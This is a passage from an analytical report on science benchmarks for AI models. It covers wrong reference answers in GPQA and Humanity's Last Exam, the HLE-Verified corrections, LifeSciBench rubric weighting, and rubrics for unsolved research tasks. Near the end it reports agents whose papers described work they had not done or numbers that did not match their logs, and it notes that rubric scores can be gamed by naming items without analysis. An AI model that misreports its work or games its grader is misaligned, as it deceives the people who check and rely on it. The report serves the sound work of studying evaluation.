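GPQA-Diamond is under the same pressure, but its second condition, that both specialists agree with the writer, works in the opposite direction. Suppose each specialist gets a sound question right 70% of the time and picks the writer's wrong answer on a faulty one 20% of the time. The condition would then keep 49% of the sound questions but only 4% of the faulty ones. Of the same 1,000 drafts, about 466 sound questions and two faulty ones would remain. Even if the outsiders then solved half of the sound questions and neither of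 the faulty ones, fewer than 1% of the questions finally kept would be faulty. This calculation assumes that the specialists' mistakes are independent, which is too generous, since a misleading question can lead both to the same wrong answer.

High scores provide a separate check on the reference answers. GPT-5.2 scored 92% on GPQA, so at most about 8% of the reference answers can be wrong, unless the model reproduces the errors. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA-Diamond from its combined index in September 2026 because models had reached the top of the scale. The test can no longer separate the best models, but its reference answers are easier to trust than when scores were low.

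The argument also applies to the difficulty filters of FrontierScience and Terminal-Bench-Science. Terminal-Bench-Science uses a program instead of a reference answer, but a faulty test that rejects correct work also makes a task look hard.

### How many answers in Humanity's Last Exam are wrong

Phan and colleagues arranged two checks of 300 questions each before the set's final release. Specialists from leading US research universities reviewed the questions, and the original contributors could reply to objections. Phan and colleagues used the first check to find common kinds of imprecise question, then removed or revised similar ones. After the second, they estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public set. With 300 questions, the margin of error is about four percentage points.

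In July 2025, FutureHouse, the research organisation that produced LAB-Bench, compared chemistry and biology answers in HLE with the published literature and announced that about 30% were likely wrong. Phan and colleagues then arranged their own review of a subset on biology, chemistry and health. They found disagreement on about 18% of the questions when several reviewers and the contributor could discuss each case. The figure rose to 25% when they counted every question to which at least one reviewer objected, a rule they consider closer to FutureHouse's method.

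Much of the difference between 18% and 30% therefore comes from what each side counts as an error. In defence of their answers, Phan and colleagues say that in several cases one reviewer knew of a decisive paper, sometimes decades old, that the others had missed. They add that some questions draw on contributors' own experiments, so the literature may not contain the answer, and that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option, which a reviewer looking for a perfect answer might reject.

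The point about old papers is convincing, since a lone reviewer can easily miss something, but the point about unpublished experiments is weaker. Such experiments may well defend an answer against the charge that it is wrong, but nobody outside one laboratory can confirm that it is right. This fits poorly with the original paper's claim that every question has a known solution that is unambiguous and easy to verify. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE contributors repeat the claim in the version that *Nature* published in 2026 under the title *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*.

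Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, independently reviewed 99 of HLE's physics questions in detail and found that 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or physically impossible. The 99 are not a random sample of HLE's physics questions, because the team was choosing text questions that require several steps of reasoning and have short answers. If the sample were random, the result would be compatible with an error rate between 10% and 25%.

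### What HLE-Verified changed

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to check and repair the whole set. They split each item into the question, the final answer and the contributor's explanation. Outside specialists judged whether each part was valid, several models attempted the question up to eight times each, and specialists on the team made the final decision. They left items unchanged if the question and answer were both sound.

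Next, two independent teams of specialists proposed repairs for items that seemed fixable, and models generated more. In-house specialists chose or combined the proposals, aiming for the smallest edit that made each item correct without changing what it tested. Zhai and colleagues kept 668 of the 2,500 items unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain.

Not all of the 1,143 revisions corrected a wrong answer. Some items had an ambiguous question or a misprinted formula. Others had a correct question and answer but a faulty explanation, which doesn't affect scores because the grader never uses it.

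The published scores are enough to estimate how many items had a changed question or answer. If a share c of the items changed in this way and everything else stayed the same, the gain on the full set equals c times the gain on the changed items. GPT-5.2 gained 9.95 points on the full set and 38.04 on the changed items, so c is about 26%. The same calculation gives 26% for four of the other six models, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two. Zhai and colleagues ran these tests on HLE's 2,158 text questions, so about 560 items had a changed question or answer. The team must have corrected fewer wrong answers than that.

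Reviewers judged the reference answer to be wrong for 36.8% of the mathematics items that did not pass unchanged, and for 38.2% of those in biology and medicine. These percentages leave out the 668 items that passed, so the shares for all of HLE's items in these subjects are smaller. The uncertain items may contain more wrong answers that nobody has confirmed.

Zhai and colleagues sort the faults into 19 types. Five concern the question, ten the explanation and four the answer. An answer can be wrong, incomplete, too vague to check, or unclearly written. In every subject they repaired, most of the faulty answers were wrong, while the faults in the questions varied more.

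| Subject | Most common fault in the question | Share of answer faults that were plainly wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | notation or terms that distort the meaning (40.0%) | 89.4% |
| Physics | ambiguous or contradictory wording (57.1%) | 80.0% |
| Chemistry | notation or terms that distort the meaning (56.5%) | 71.4% |
| Biology and medicine | false factual premise (33.3%) | 97.2% |
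| Computer science | notation or terms that distort the meaning (94.6%) | 78.1% |

Each percentage is a share of the faults of that kind within one subject, so the table shows what usually goes wrong in that subject, but not how often. The percentages for physics are less reliable because it had few repaired faults.

One medical item described a complete palsy of the oculomotor nerve, which moves most of the muscles around the eye, and the reference answer placed the damage in the reticular formation. The nerve starts in the midbrain, so a model that knew the anatomy well would have lost the point. In a chemistry item, the error was in the question, which gave incorrect molecular masses for a complex of three proteins and three lipids, so the numbers could not add up. With the correct masses, the lipid comes out at 1,501 daltons, which matches cardiolipin, a fat found in cell membranes.

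A computer science item is more debatable. In speculative decoding, a small language model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each word. The item asked how often the drafts are accepted if the same model does both jobs. The original answer was slightly less than always, because graphics processors round numbers differently in the two roles. Zhai and colleagues changed it to always, which is correct in theory and the better answer to a question about the method, but an engineer who has watched such a system run might reasonably defend the original.

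The label "uncertain" covers several situations, including a lack of suitable experts and disagreement among specialists. Zhai and colleagues attempted repairs only in the five subjects in the table, where they thought others could reproduce a correction. Among the items that did not pass unchanged, roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the answers in physics, engineering and the humanities remained undecided. These proportions reflect the limits of the audit at least as much as the quality of the questions.

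### Whether the corrections can be trusted

Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, whose Qwen team develops language models, and they used models at several points in the process. They might therefore have favoured Qwen, or the specialists might have been swayed by the models' answers.

There is little sign of the former. Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained 8.2 points on the full set, and four of the other six models for which Zhai and colleagues give figures gained more. It tied with Claude Opus 4.5 on the original HLE and fell slightly behind it on the corrected version. The order of the models was otherwise the same.

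It is harder to rule out that the reference answers drifted toward the models' answers. If a specialist replaces a correct reference answer with a wrong one that many models gave, the models' scores go up. The gains of 30 to 40 points on the changed items are therefore not enough to show that the new answers are right.

The difficulty filter is another possible explanation for these gains. Sound questions got into HLE because the filtering models found them too hard, but faulty ones could get in even if they were quite easy. Once corrected, the faulty questions should therefore be easier for models than the rest of the set, and the scores are consistent with this. GPT-5.2 scored 14% on the changed items before correction and 52% afterwards, compared with about 40% on the unchanged items (calculated from its full-set score). All seven models scored higher on the corrected items than on the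 unchanged ones, by 1 to 19 points.

Drift towards the models' answers would produce the same pattern. Clearer wording might also make the repaired questions easier. The unchanged items include the uncertain ones, some of which probably still have wrong answers. The comparison therefore supports the filter argument but is not conclusive.

Zhai and colleagues describe several safeguards. They used the models' answers as a reason to recheck an item, and did not count agreement among models as proof. Outside specialists judged every item, including those that models got right, because an audit of only the models' failures would find only errors that lower scores, and correcting those could only raise scores. They told the models to return nothing when unsure, and put items that specialists could not confirm in the uncertain group. They also released a record of the changes so that other specialists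 can dispute them.

These are sensible precautions, but their effect is difficult to judge. The specialists who made the final decisions worked for the team, and Zhai and colleagues don't report how often the two outside teams agreed or how often specialists overruled the models. The appendix also includes a prompt that tells a model to act as the "final adjudicator" and choose between three proposed repairs. According to the main text, model output never replaced an expert's decision. If so, this step only produced a suggestion. Some of the gains given in the text also differ from those in the results table by up to about one point, which suggests haste.

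One published correction is easy to check. The question asked for the dimension of a certain space of differential forms on n-dimensional projective space, and the corrected answer, n(n + 1)/2, agrees with a standard result in algebraic geometry. A few such checks don't establish that hundreds of other corrections are right. The strongest support for the audit comes from other reviews of the questions. Phan and colleagues, FutureHouse, and Yeadon and colleagues found faults in about 15% to 30% of the questions they checked, depending on the subject and on what counted as a fault. It is safe to conclude that HLE has far more wrong answers than a set of ordinary exam questions would, but not that every corrected answer is right.

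### From 8% to 74%

Scores on HLE have risen quickly since the paper first appeared in January 2025. The following results used different question sets and rules, so they show the direction of progress better than its exact speed.

| Date | Model | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | o1 | 8.0% | all questions |
| April 2025 | leading model on Scale AI's list | 18.6% | text questions |
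| 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | text questions |
| 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 55.5% | text questions |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 74.2% | with tools |

The January 2025 figure comes from Phan and colleagues, and the April one from Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025). Zhai and colleagues measured Gemini 3 Pro on the uncorrected questions, and Artificial Analysis measured Claude Fable 5. The last figure comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). Tools such as web search can help a model find information it does not remember, so part of the final increase may come from tools rather than a better model.

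The initial scores were low by design. If contributors keep only questions that certain models fail, those models will score close to zero, however good they are. Phan and colleagues acknowledge this and attribute the remaining few per cent mostly to chance, because a model may fail a question once and solve it the next time. o1 was one of the models used to filter the questions. o3-mini was not, and it scored 13.4% on the text questions in the same paper. Its lead over o1 may be partly because nobody had removed the questions it could answer.

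Wrong reference answers distort high scores more than low ones. Suppose that all of the 15.4% of questions on which experts disagreed have wrong reference answers, and that no model matches them. The highest possible score would then be about 85%. A model that scores 8% misses 92% of the questions, and wrong reference answers would account for only a sixth of those misses. A model that scores 74.2% misses 25.8%, and wrong reference answers would account for 60% of those misses, so more than half of the remaining gap would not reflect what models cannot yet do.

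Wrong reference answers also make models look more overconfident than they are. Models taking HLE state how confident they are in each answer, and their calibration error is zero if they are right as often as their stated confidence implies. A model that correctly answers "midbrain" with 95% confidence will seem badly overconfident if the reference answer is wrong. On the items that Zhai and colleagues changed, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28. On the full set it fell only from 45 to 36, so most of the overconfidence measured on HLE is probably real.

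Two new versions of HLE have come out in response. HLE-Rolling is a copy that is updated as people report errors. According to Scale Labs, the version of 17 September 2026 includes a year of corrections and replaces some easy questions with harder ones from a private reserve. The aim is to give researchers a benchmark to switch to once models reach the original's "noise ceiling", the score above which errors in the questions hide further progress.

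HLE-Diamond is a smaller set that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI made by cleaning and refining the original questions with help from researchers. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes it as 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge. Images accompany 272 of them (27%), compared with about 14% in the full HLE. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it without tools in October 2026. This score is not comparable with those in the table because the questions are different. Artificial Analysis also warns against comparing it with its own earlier HLE results, which cover text questions only. A model that cannot read images still has to answer all 1,000 questions, so its score partly reflects that limitation.

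Removing easy questions from a benchmark works against efforts to clean it. HLE-Rolling removes questions that models answer correctly, and these are the questions whose reference answers are most likely to be right. Any errors that the clean-up missed then make up a larger share of what is left. The same arithmetic applies to CritPt, a set of 70 research-level physics problems. Artificial Analysis reports results on a hard subset of 40, having dropped the 30 that seven leading models solved in all five attempts. If three of the original 70 had wrong reference answers that the models never matched, all three would be among the 40, and the error rate would rise from 4% to 7.5%.

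## How a rubric turns a specialist's judgement into points

If a reference answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly gets no credit for the item. A rubric divides the credit among many criteria, so one mistaken criterion usually affects only a few points. But the specialist must also decide how much each part of a good response is worth, and two specialists who agree on the facts may disagree about that. LifeSciBench, OpenAI's set of 750 life-science tasks, uses rubrics to grade every response, and its paper includes six of them, some shortened.

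### Writing 19,020 criteria

Liu, Ho and colleagues began developing *LifeSciBench* by asking practising life scientists which workflows they used most often. They sorted the answers into seven groups: handling evidence, analysis, design and optimisation, scientific reasoning, validation and operations, translation (connecting laboratory findings to patients) and scientific communication. The groups differ in size, and OpenAI counts only nine tasks in scientific communication.

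The 173 authors all had doctorates and at least two years' experience in the biotechnology or pharmaceutical industry. They wrote each question as a scientist might put it to a knowledgeable colleague, attached any files it needed, and wrote a rubric for it. The rubrics have 19,020 criteria, about 25 per task. The authors followed six rules for writing criteria. The examples shown here are invented criteria for the EcoRI item that would break those rules.

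| Rule | What a criterion must do | A criterion that breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | describe a concrete property of the response | "Shows a good grasp of enzymes" |
| Atomicity | test one claim, calculation, decision or constraint | "Names the temperature and adds a control" |
| Evaluability | allow a yes or no from the response alone | "Would work in our laboratory" |
| Grounding | rest on the prompt, its files, accepted facts or expert consensus | "Blames a bad batch of enzyme" |
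| Non-redundancy | avoid counting the same requirement twice | "Says 65 °C is too hot", next to "Says the temperature is too high" |
| Operational usefulness | reward what helps with the decision at hand | "Gives the year EcoRI was discovered" |

None of the six rules covers how many points a criterion should get. In the printed rubrics, single criteria are worth from 0.5 to 12 points. One is worth 3.7 points, which seems hard to justify over 4.

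Accepted tasks went through an average of six automated review cycles, which the authors ran themselves, and each had at least two rounds of review by specialists. Reviewers checked the facts and the wording, whether the task needed real scientific judgement, and whether the question asked for everything that the rubric rewarded. Every task needed either a verifiable answer or at least 90% agreement among specialists in the field, which means unanimity when there are fewer than ten. This rule keeps one author's eccentric opinion from affecting models' scores, but it probably also removes the questions that demand the most judgement, those on which good scientists disagree.

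Another 453 specialists who had not written tasks then rated the finished benchmark. At least 96% agreed that the tasks were realistic, tested the right skills, had a sound scientific basis and were useful for assessing models. The share who strongly agreed that the tasks were realistic is 86.8% in the paper and 90.4% in OpenAI's announcement. Ratings this high are reassuring but hard to interpret without a comparison. The specialists who rated VIALS in a blind comparison with other tasks gave much lower ratings. The LifeSciBench reviewers also judged tasks as a whole, so their approval is only weak evidence that each criterion has the right number of points.

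### From criteria to a score

If criterion k is worth pₖ points, and vₖ is 1 when the response meets it and 0 when it does not, the normalised score for a task is

score = Σ pₖvₖ / Σ pₖ

*Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) gives the same rule with weights that add up to one, which shows that only a criterion's share of the total matters. Six points are 6% of a 100-point rubric but 8% of a 72-point one.

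LifeSciBench reports two main figures, an average normalised score and a pass rate. The average counts every task equally, regardless of the length of its rubric. The pass rate uses a threshold of 70% of the points.

In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), Chen, Han and colleagues distinguish analytic rubrics, which grade several dimensions of quality, from atomic rubrics, which reduce each criterion to a single yes-or-no statement. K-Bench, with its ratings from 0 to 10, is analytic, while LifeSciBench is mostly atomic. FrontierScience lies somewhere between them. In a sample rubric from OpenAI's *Evaluating AI’s ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025), each item shown is worth one point, and a response that mentions the right process without explaining it gets half a point. Half points reduce the penalty for a near miss, but the grader then has to decide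 what counts as an explanation.

### Worked example: a cervical cancer sample

One LifeSciBench task gives the model data on which genes are active at many small spots across a slice of cervical tumour. The model must sort the spots into four clusters by gene activity, name the main cell type in each, and recommend "the 1–2 most promising targeted therapies". Each therapy attacks cells that carry a particular protein, its target antigen, so a good target is common in the tumour and rare elsewhere. The model must also give figures for how common each recommended target is in tumour and non-tumour spots.

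The table gives the printed points and the marks for two imaginary responses. Both describe the clusters correctly and recommend enfortumab vedotin, a drug that targets the antigen NECTIN4. The second also recommends patritumab deruxtecan, which targets HER3.

| Criterion | Points | One therapy | Two therapies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two clusters are tumour | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| One cluster is cancer-associated fibroblasts | 5 | 5 | 5 |
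| One cluster is stroma (supporting tissue) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| There is no immune cluster | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| F3 is a possible target, with four figures | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| TROP2 and HER2 are possible targets | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| NECTIN4 is a possible target | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| HER3 is a possible target | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| NECTIN4 is a possible target for this patient | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| HER3 is a possible target for this patient | 5 | 0 | 5 |
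| Enfortumab vedotin is an option, though not yet standard care | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Patritumab deruxtecan is an option | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Drugs that release the immune system's brakes may work poorly | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **76** | **47 (62%)** | **61 (80%)** |

A pass needs 53.2 of the 76 points, so the first response fails and the second passes, yet both followed the prompt, which asked for one or two therapies. The first response could pass without a second recommendation by listing the other four antigens as possible targets, which would add 12 points and bring it to 59. The printed rubric has no penalties, so a longer list cannot lower the score.

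However, the printed rubric leaves out some criteria. According to the caption in the paper's appendix, the full rubric has criteria for the figures the prompt requests for all five antigens, but the printed version includes these only for F3, where they are worth six points. If they are also worth six points for each of the other four antigens, the full rubric totals exactly 100. The one-therapy response would then earn 53 and the two-therapy response 73 if they included all the requested figures, which would leave the verdicts unchanged, but both would fail without the figures.

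The example also shows how hard the six rules are to follow. The criterion for enfortumab vedotin tests two things at once, so a response that names the drug but omits the caveat should earn nothing. The criterion for patritumab deruxtecan requires no such caveat. A response earns points for naming NECTIN4 as a possible target and again for naming it as a possible target for this patient, which comes close to counting the same requirement twice.

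### Weights that another specialist could defend

The printed rubric gives 30 of its 76 points for identifying the clusters. The recommendation depends on telling tumour from healthy tissue, but that comparison needs only the first criterion, which identifies the tumour clusters. Telling fibroblasts from other supporting tissue makes little difference to the choice of drug, so an oncologist might prefer to give those points to the recommendation.

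A change of this kind can reverse the order of two responses. Suppose one response describes all four clusters correctly but recommends only the NECTIN4 drug, as above, and scores 47 points. Another identifies only the tumour clusters but recommends both drugs, and scores 38. If the cluster criteria were worth half as much, the rubric would total 61 points and the second response would lead by 33 to 32. The two would tie if the cluster criteria were worth 55% of their printed points.

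Specialists with sound evidence could also disagree about which drug to recommend. Tisotumab vedotin targets F3 and has US approval for some advanced cervical cancers, so a specialist might well recommend it. The printed rubric accepts F3 as a possible target but gives no points for recommending the drug. A response that recommended it would earn 42 of 76 points and fail, even with perfect clusters, all the F3 points and the caveat about immune drugs. The rubric's author could reasonably reply that the prompt asks for a choice based on differences in expression, and 80% to 90% of the non-tumour spots also have F3.

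Experts may also assign weights that don't match their own view of what matters. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) at the data company Snorkel AI examined 60 expert-written rubrics for professional and command-line tasks. They compared the points for each criterion with whether a panel of five experts, simulated by a language model, considered it essential. Of the 48 rubrics that allowed a comparison, 10 tended to give more points to the less essential criteria, and the average rank correlation between points and importance was only 0.195. Some of this disagreement may come from the model's errors. The researchers also found that a response could fail the essential criterion with the fewest points and still keep about 95% of the total, though in a long rubric most criteria are worth only a few per cent.

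It is unclear how much a benchmark would improve with better weights. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) changed only how the criteria and verdicts were combined, and found no consistent gain. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026), replacing equal weights with a benchmark's official ones lowered exact agreement in four of ten settings and made no difference in two. If good responses tend to meet most criteria and bad ones few, almost any weights will put them in the same order. Weights matter when a response is strong on one part and weak on another, as in the cervical cancer example.

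*ReFigBench* (2026) shows how benchmark makers can check whether a result depends on the rubric's weights. It asks models to rebuild scientific figures as editable slides, and gives 25 of 100 points for how editable the result is. The paper recalculates the scores under twelve sets of weights to see whether a specialised workflow still beats a direct one. For GPT-5.5 in the coding tool Codex, the specialised workflow stayed ahead until editability made up nearly half the rubric. For MiniMax-M3, the lead changed almost exactly at the default weight, so the result was weak evidence of which workflow was better. This check uses only the recorded scores and needs no new responses or grading.

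### Average score and pass rate

The two headline figures for LifeSciBench give the same ranking of five models but different impressions of how good they are.

| Model | Average score | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Rosalind | 0.576 | 36.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.519 | 25.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.515 | 23.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.479 | 20.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.399 | 13.0% |

GPT-Rosalind, which OpenAI specialised for the life sciences, has an average score 11% higher than GPT-5.5's and a pass rate 40% higher. The pass rate can rise faster than the average score because a modest gain in points takes some responses over the 70% pass mark.

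The two figures together also indicate how bad the failures were. A passing response earns between 70% and 100% of the points. For GPT-Rosalind to average 57.6% with a pass rate of 36.1%, its failing responses must have averaged between 34% and 51%, so a typical failure was a partial answer.

Models answered tasks more than once, so each task has its own pass rate. Liu and colleagues found 109 tasks, about 15% of the benchmark, on which GPT-Rosalind passed less than 20% of the time but still earned at least half the points on average. They suggest that the model missed a constraint, used the wrong evidence, left a calculation incomplete or failed to turn its reasoning into a usable decision. The 70% threshold also contributes, because a response with 65% of the points fails but would pass at 60%. The paper gives no reason for this choice of threshold, which FrontierScience also uses. OpenAI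 sometimes calls the result an "exact" pass rate, although a response can pass with 30% of the points missing.

Every model failed 171 of the tasks on every attempt. Some of these tasks are no doubt very hard, but a faulty rubric can produce the same result, just as a wrong reference answer makes an easy question look hard.

GPT-Rosalind's improvement over GPT-5.5 depended on the type of criterion.

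| What the criterion asks for | Gain over GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|
| Explaining a mechanism | +0.086 |
| Designing an experiment | +0.079 |
| Critique or validation | +0.078 |
| Generating or constructing an output | +0.001 |

Liu and colleagues infer that models have improved more in general reasoning than in the precise use of specialised formats such as DNA sequences and chemical structures. This is plausible, but criteria that require exact answers are also harder to satisfy, because a model can explain a mechanism correctly in many ways, while a single wrong letter makes a DNA sequence wrong. OpenAI accepts that stricter grading may explain some of the low pass rates on exact answers, which for GPT-Rosalind were 14.8% on numerical tasks and 24.0% on sequences and structures. It adds that these failures still matter because a laboratory needs a sequence it can use as written.

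Later results are harder to interpret because the type of score isn't always given. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported LifeSciBench results of 60.3% for GPT-6 Astra and 59.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, without stating whether these were average scores or pass rates. 60.3% would be slightly better than GPT-Rosalind's average score of 57.6%, but far above its pass rate of 36.1%. The tasks may also differ, since a footnote calls the set "LifeSciBench Gold v1".

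### When points make up for one another

Adding up points lets strength in one part of a response make up for weakness in another, which is sometimes what the specialist wants. One LifeSciBench task describes an antibody against PILRA, an immune receptor linked to Alzheimer's disease. Researchers tested it in mice that carried human microglia, the brain's own immune cells. The task is to decide whether the results are enough proof of concept to support the antibody as a treatment. The rubric, which the paper prints in full, gives 5 of 72 points for the correct verdict, that the results are not enough. The other ten criteria are reasons for doubt, such as the mouse model's failure to capture immune cells outside the brain. A response that gave every reason but reached the wrong verdict would earn 93%. Few responses would be so inconsistent, and giving little credit for the verdict makes sense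 because a language model could guess it.

Another complete rubric is harder to defend. The task is to critique a study in which researchers used chemical marks on DNA to estimate biological age and concluded that a liver disease speeds up ageing. The rubric gives 18 points for explaining why this conclusion doesn't follow, 24 for faults in how they processed the data, and 26 for a technical mistake in how they combined duplicate measurements. A response could miss every problem with the conclusion and still pass with 50 of 68 points (74%), while one that explained those problems and all the processing faults but missed the mistake with the duplicates would fail with 62%. Many readers of the study would find the second response more useful.

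Letting correct steps make up for wrong ones makes least sense when a single mistake ruins the result. A third task asks for a plan to join three pieces of DNA by Golden Gate cloning, which relies on matching four-letter ends. If the criteria left out of the printed version follow the same pattern as the rest, the rubric totals 100 points. A model would lose 6 points for one wrong end, or 8.5 if it repeated the mistake when listing the ends. The plan would still pass with more than 90%, but the pieces would not join as intended. LABBench2 avoids this problem in its cloning tasks by using a program to test the complete plan.

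A benchmark can instead require every condition to hold. *scBench-Long* (2026), a benchmark of long analyses in single-cell biology, passes or fails a model on the final scientific outcome and uses rubric points only to diagnose where it went wrong. The paper acknowledges that a model can solve many of the subproblems and still fail, and that fixed grading also penalises valid conclusions that the benchmark's makers did not anticipate.

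Requiring a response to meet every criterion also magnifies small errors. Suppose a rubric has 25 criteria, the LifeSciBench average, and a model meets each one 95% of the time. If the criteria are independent, the model will meet all 25 only 28% of the time, though it will almost always score at least 70%. Mistakes in the rubric have a similar effect. If 2% of criteria are wrong, about 40% of such rubrics contain at least one wrong criterion, and a correct response to those tasks cannot pass. When the points are added up instead, one wrong criterion out of 25 lowers a correct response's score by about 4%.

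A rubric can also combine the two approaches by grouping related criteria and giving a group's points only if the response meets every criterion in the group. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested this on medical advice. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to earn as many rubric points as possible, then graded its answers against separate criteria written by physicians.

| Training | Score on the physicians' criteria |
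|---|---|
| None | 54.1 |
| Points added up | 26.0 |
| Points added up, with different weights | 25.3 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must hold together | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, with one overall score for the whole list | 36.7 |

Training the model on summed rubric points raised its score on that kind of rubric from 26.6 to 32.1 but made its advice much worse by the physicians' criteria. Grouping the criteria recovered about a third of the loss, while changing their weights did not help. A single overall score worked at least as well as grouping, so the benefit may come from judging the criteria together rather than from strictness.

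A model taking a benchmark is not being trained on it, so this damage may not carry over. A second experiment in the paper is more relevant because it involved no training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and graded them again. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the score by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9, no more than the effect of a harmless paraphrase. In 195 of 300 science cases, naming an item left the score unchanged, because the criteria asked for things such as derivations. The cervical cancer rubric has both kinds of criterion. A model can earn three points for naming HER2 and one for giving F3's odds ratio, which it has to find by analysing the data.

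### Checklists drawn from a reference answer

LifeSciBench gives credit only for statements that its authors listed, and the printed rubrics deduct no points for false ones. *ExpertLongBench* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025) instead compares a response with a complete reference answer. It has 1,050 items across 11 tasks in nine fields, including descriptions of molecules and proteins and explanations of how to make a material. All items within a task use the same checklist of what an answer should cover, which specialists designed or validated. The checklist for molecules has six entries and the one for proteins has five, while one for legal documents has 41.

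Grading has three steps. First, a language model goes through the specialist's reference answer and extracts what it says under each entry of the checklist, or records that it says nothing. Another model does the same for the response. Finally, an automated judge compares the two extracts for each entry and checks whether each contains the other's meaning. This gives four measures:

- recall, the share of entries where the response contains everything in the reference;
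- precision, the share where the reference contains everything in the response;
- accuracy, the share where both are true;
- F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only if both are high.

Suppose a checklist for the failed EcoRI experiment has five entries. A response matches the reference on two. It includes everything in the reference for two more but adds a claim of its own to each, such as blaming the buffer as well as the temperature. It gets the fifth wrong. Recall is 4/5, precision is 2/5, accuracy is 2/5 and F1 is 0.53. The response would score 80% on a LifeSciBench-style rubric with one equally weighted criterion per entry and no penalties, because the extra claims would not lose it any points.

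The best of the 11 models that Ruan and colleagues tested in 2025 had an average F1 of 26.8%, although models produced some content for more than 67% of the entries that the checklists required. The models usually included the right kind of information but often got the details wrong. A rubric that gives points for mentioning a topic would not distinguish the wrong entries from the correct ones.

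This method also reduces the work of adding new items. Specialists spent more than ten hours on one legal checklist, but it then applied to 100 cases, whereas LifeSciBench needs a new rubric for every task. However, every entry counts equally, so the method cannot give more credit for the most important one. It also depends heavily on the reference answer, so it works better for a protein description, where specialists should largely agree on the content, than for the cervical cancer task. If the reference recommended the NECTIN4 drug, a well-argued case for the F3 drug would count as an error, and a correct remark missing from the reference would lower precision.

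## What the criteria catch and what they miss

Specialists usually write a rubric before any model has answered, so it covers only what they thought of in advance. To find out what it misses, researchers can regrade the same responses with a different rubric or different weights, or compare the grades with a scientist's free-form comments or with a result that a program can check.

### Rubrics for unsolved problems

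In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) used rubrics for research that nobody has done yet, so there is no reference answer. Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and computational chemistry. One was to determine how much hardware noise a quantum method can tolerate before its output fails. An agent received the original paper, its code and data, and a task description, and had to write the follow-up paper and submit its own code and logs.

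The scientists stated what a successful follow-up had to do. Claude Opus 5 turned each statement into a task description and two rubrics, which the scientists then corrected with 112 edits. The integrity rubric covers whether the work can be trusted, for example whether the numbers in the paper match the logs. The direction rubric covers the required files and the scientist's own conditions for success. The task description states all the conditions, so agents did not have to guess them.

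The edits mattered because the grading is strict. For a project on modelling the forces between metal atoms, the scientist deleted two of the draft's five targets, a check on the model's symmetry and a measurement of its speed. Under the strict rule, which gives the benchmark's main result, a submission must pass every item on integrity, completeness and the scientist's conditions, so a single unnecessary item could make a good paper fail. Lee and colleagues also report a looser rule, under which a submission meets a condition if it passes at least 90% of the items.

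Nine agents wrote 15 papers each, and none of the 135 was valid. The table shows how many papers met each condition, calculated from the published percentages.

| Condition | Every item passed | At least 90% passed |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | 21 | 31 |
| Completeness | 1 | 15 |
| The scientist's conditions for success | 0 | 12 |

The 114 papers that failed on integrity often had more than one fault. In 90, the paper did not match its code, in 85, its numbers did not match the recorded evidence, and in 68, it reported work that the agent had not done.

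The 90% rule is reasonable for completeness, where one missing log could otherwise fail a submission. It makes little sense for integrity, because passing the other items doesn't make a paper with an invented result more trustworthy. The drawback of the strict rule is that every agent scores zero, though the share of items passed still separates them. On the direction rubric, that share ranged from 44% for GLM-5.3 to 84% for GPT-6 Astra, which was also the judge.

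### What the scientists criticised after reading the papers

To check the rubrics, Lee and colleagues gave each original paper's author three of the follow-ups, in random order and without the agents' names. For each follow-up, the author said whether it had achieved its goal, what major weaknesses a reviewer would point out, and whether it came near the original in quality and impact. The rubrics were meant to measure only whether a follow-up had achieved its goal.

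The team split the answers by hand into separate criticisms and looked for rubric items that addressed each one. Coverage is the share of criticisms with at least one such item. Agreement is the share of covered criticisms on which the automated grade matched the scientist's opinion. The main figures below are averages over papers, and those in brackets pool all the criticisms. The last column combines the pooled coverage and agreement figures.

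| Question | Criticisms | Coverage | Agreement where covered | Covered and agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal achieved | 41 | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) | 41 (100%) |
| Major weaknesses | 133 | 97% (94%) | 80% (83%) | 104 (78%) |
| Quality and impact | 73 | 89% (75%) | 69% (64%) | 35 (48%) |

On the quality and impact question, coverage was 89%, but the automated grading reproduced fewer than half of the scientists' individual criticisms when these were pooled across papers. The pooled figure is lower because the missed criticisms were concentrated in the papers that drew the most criticism. The 89% figure is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 52% to 100%.

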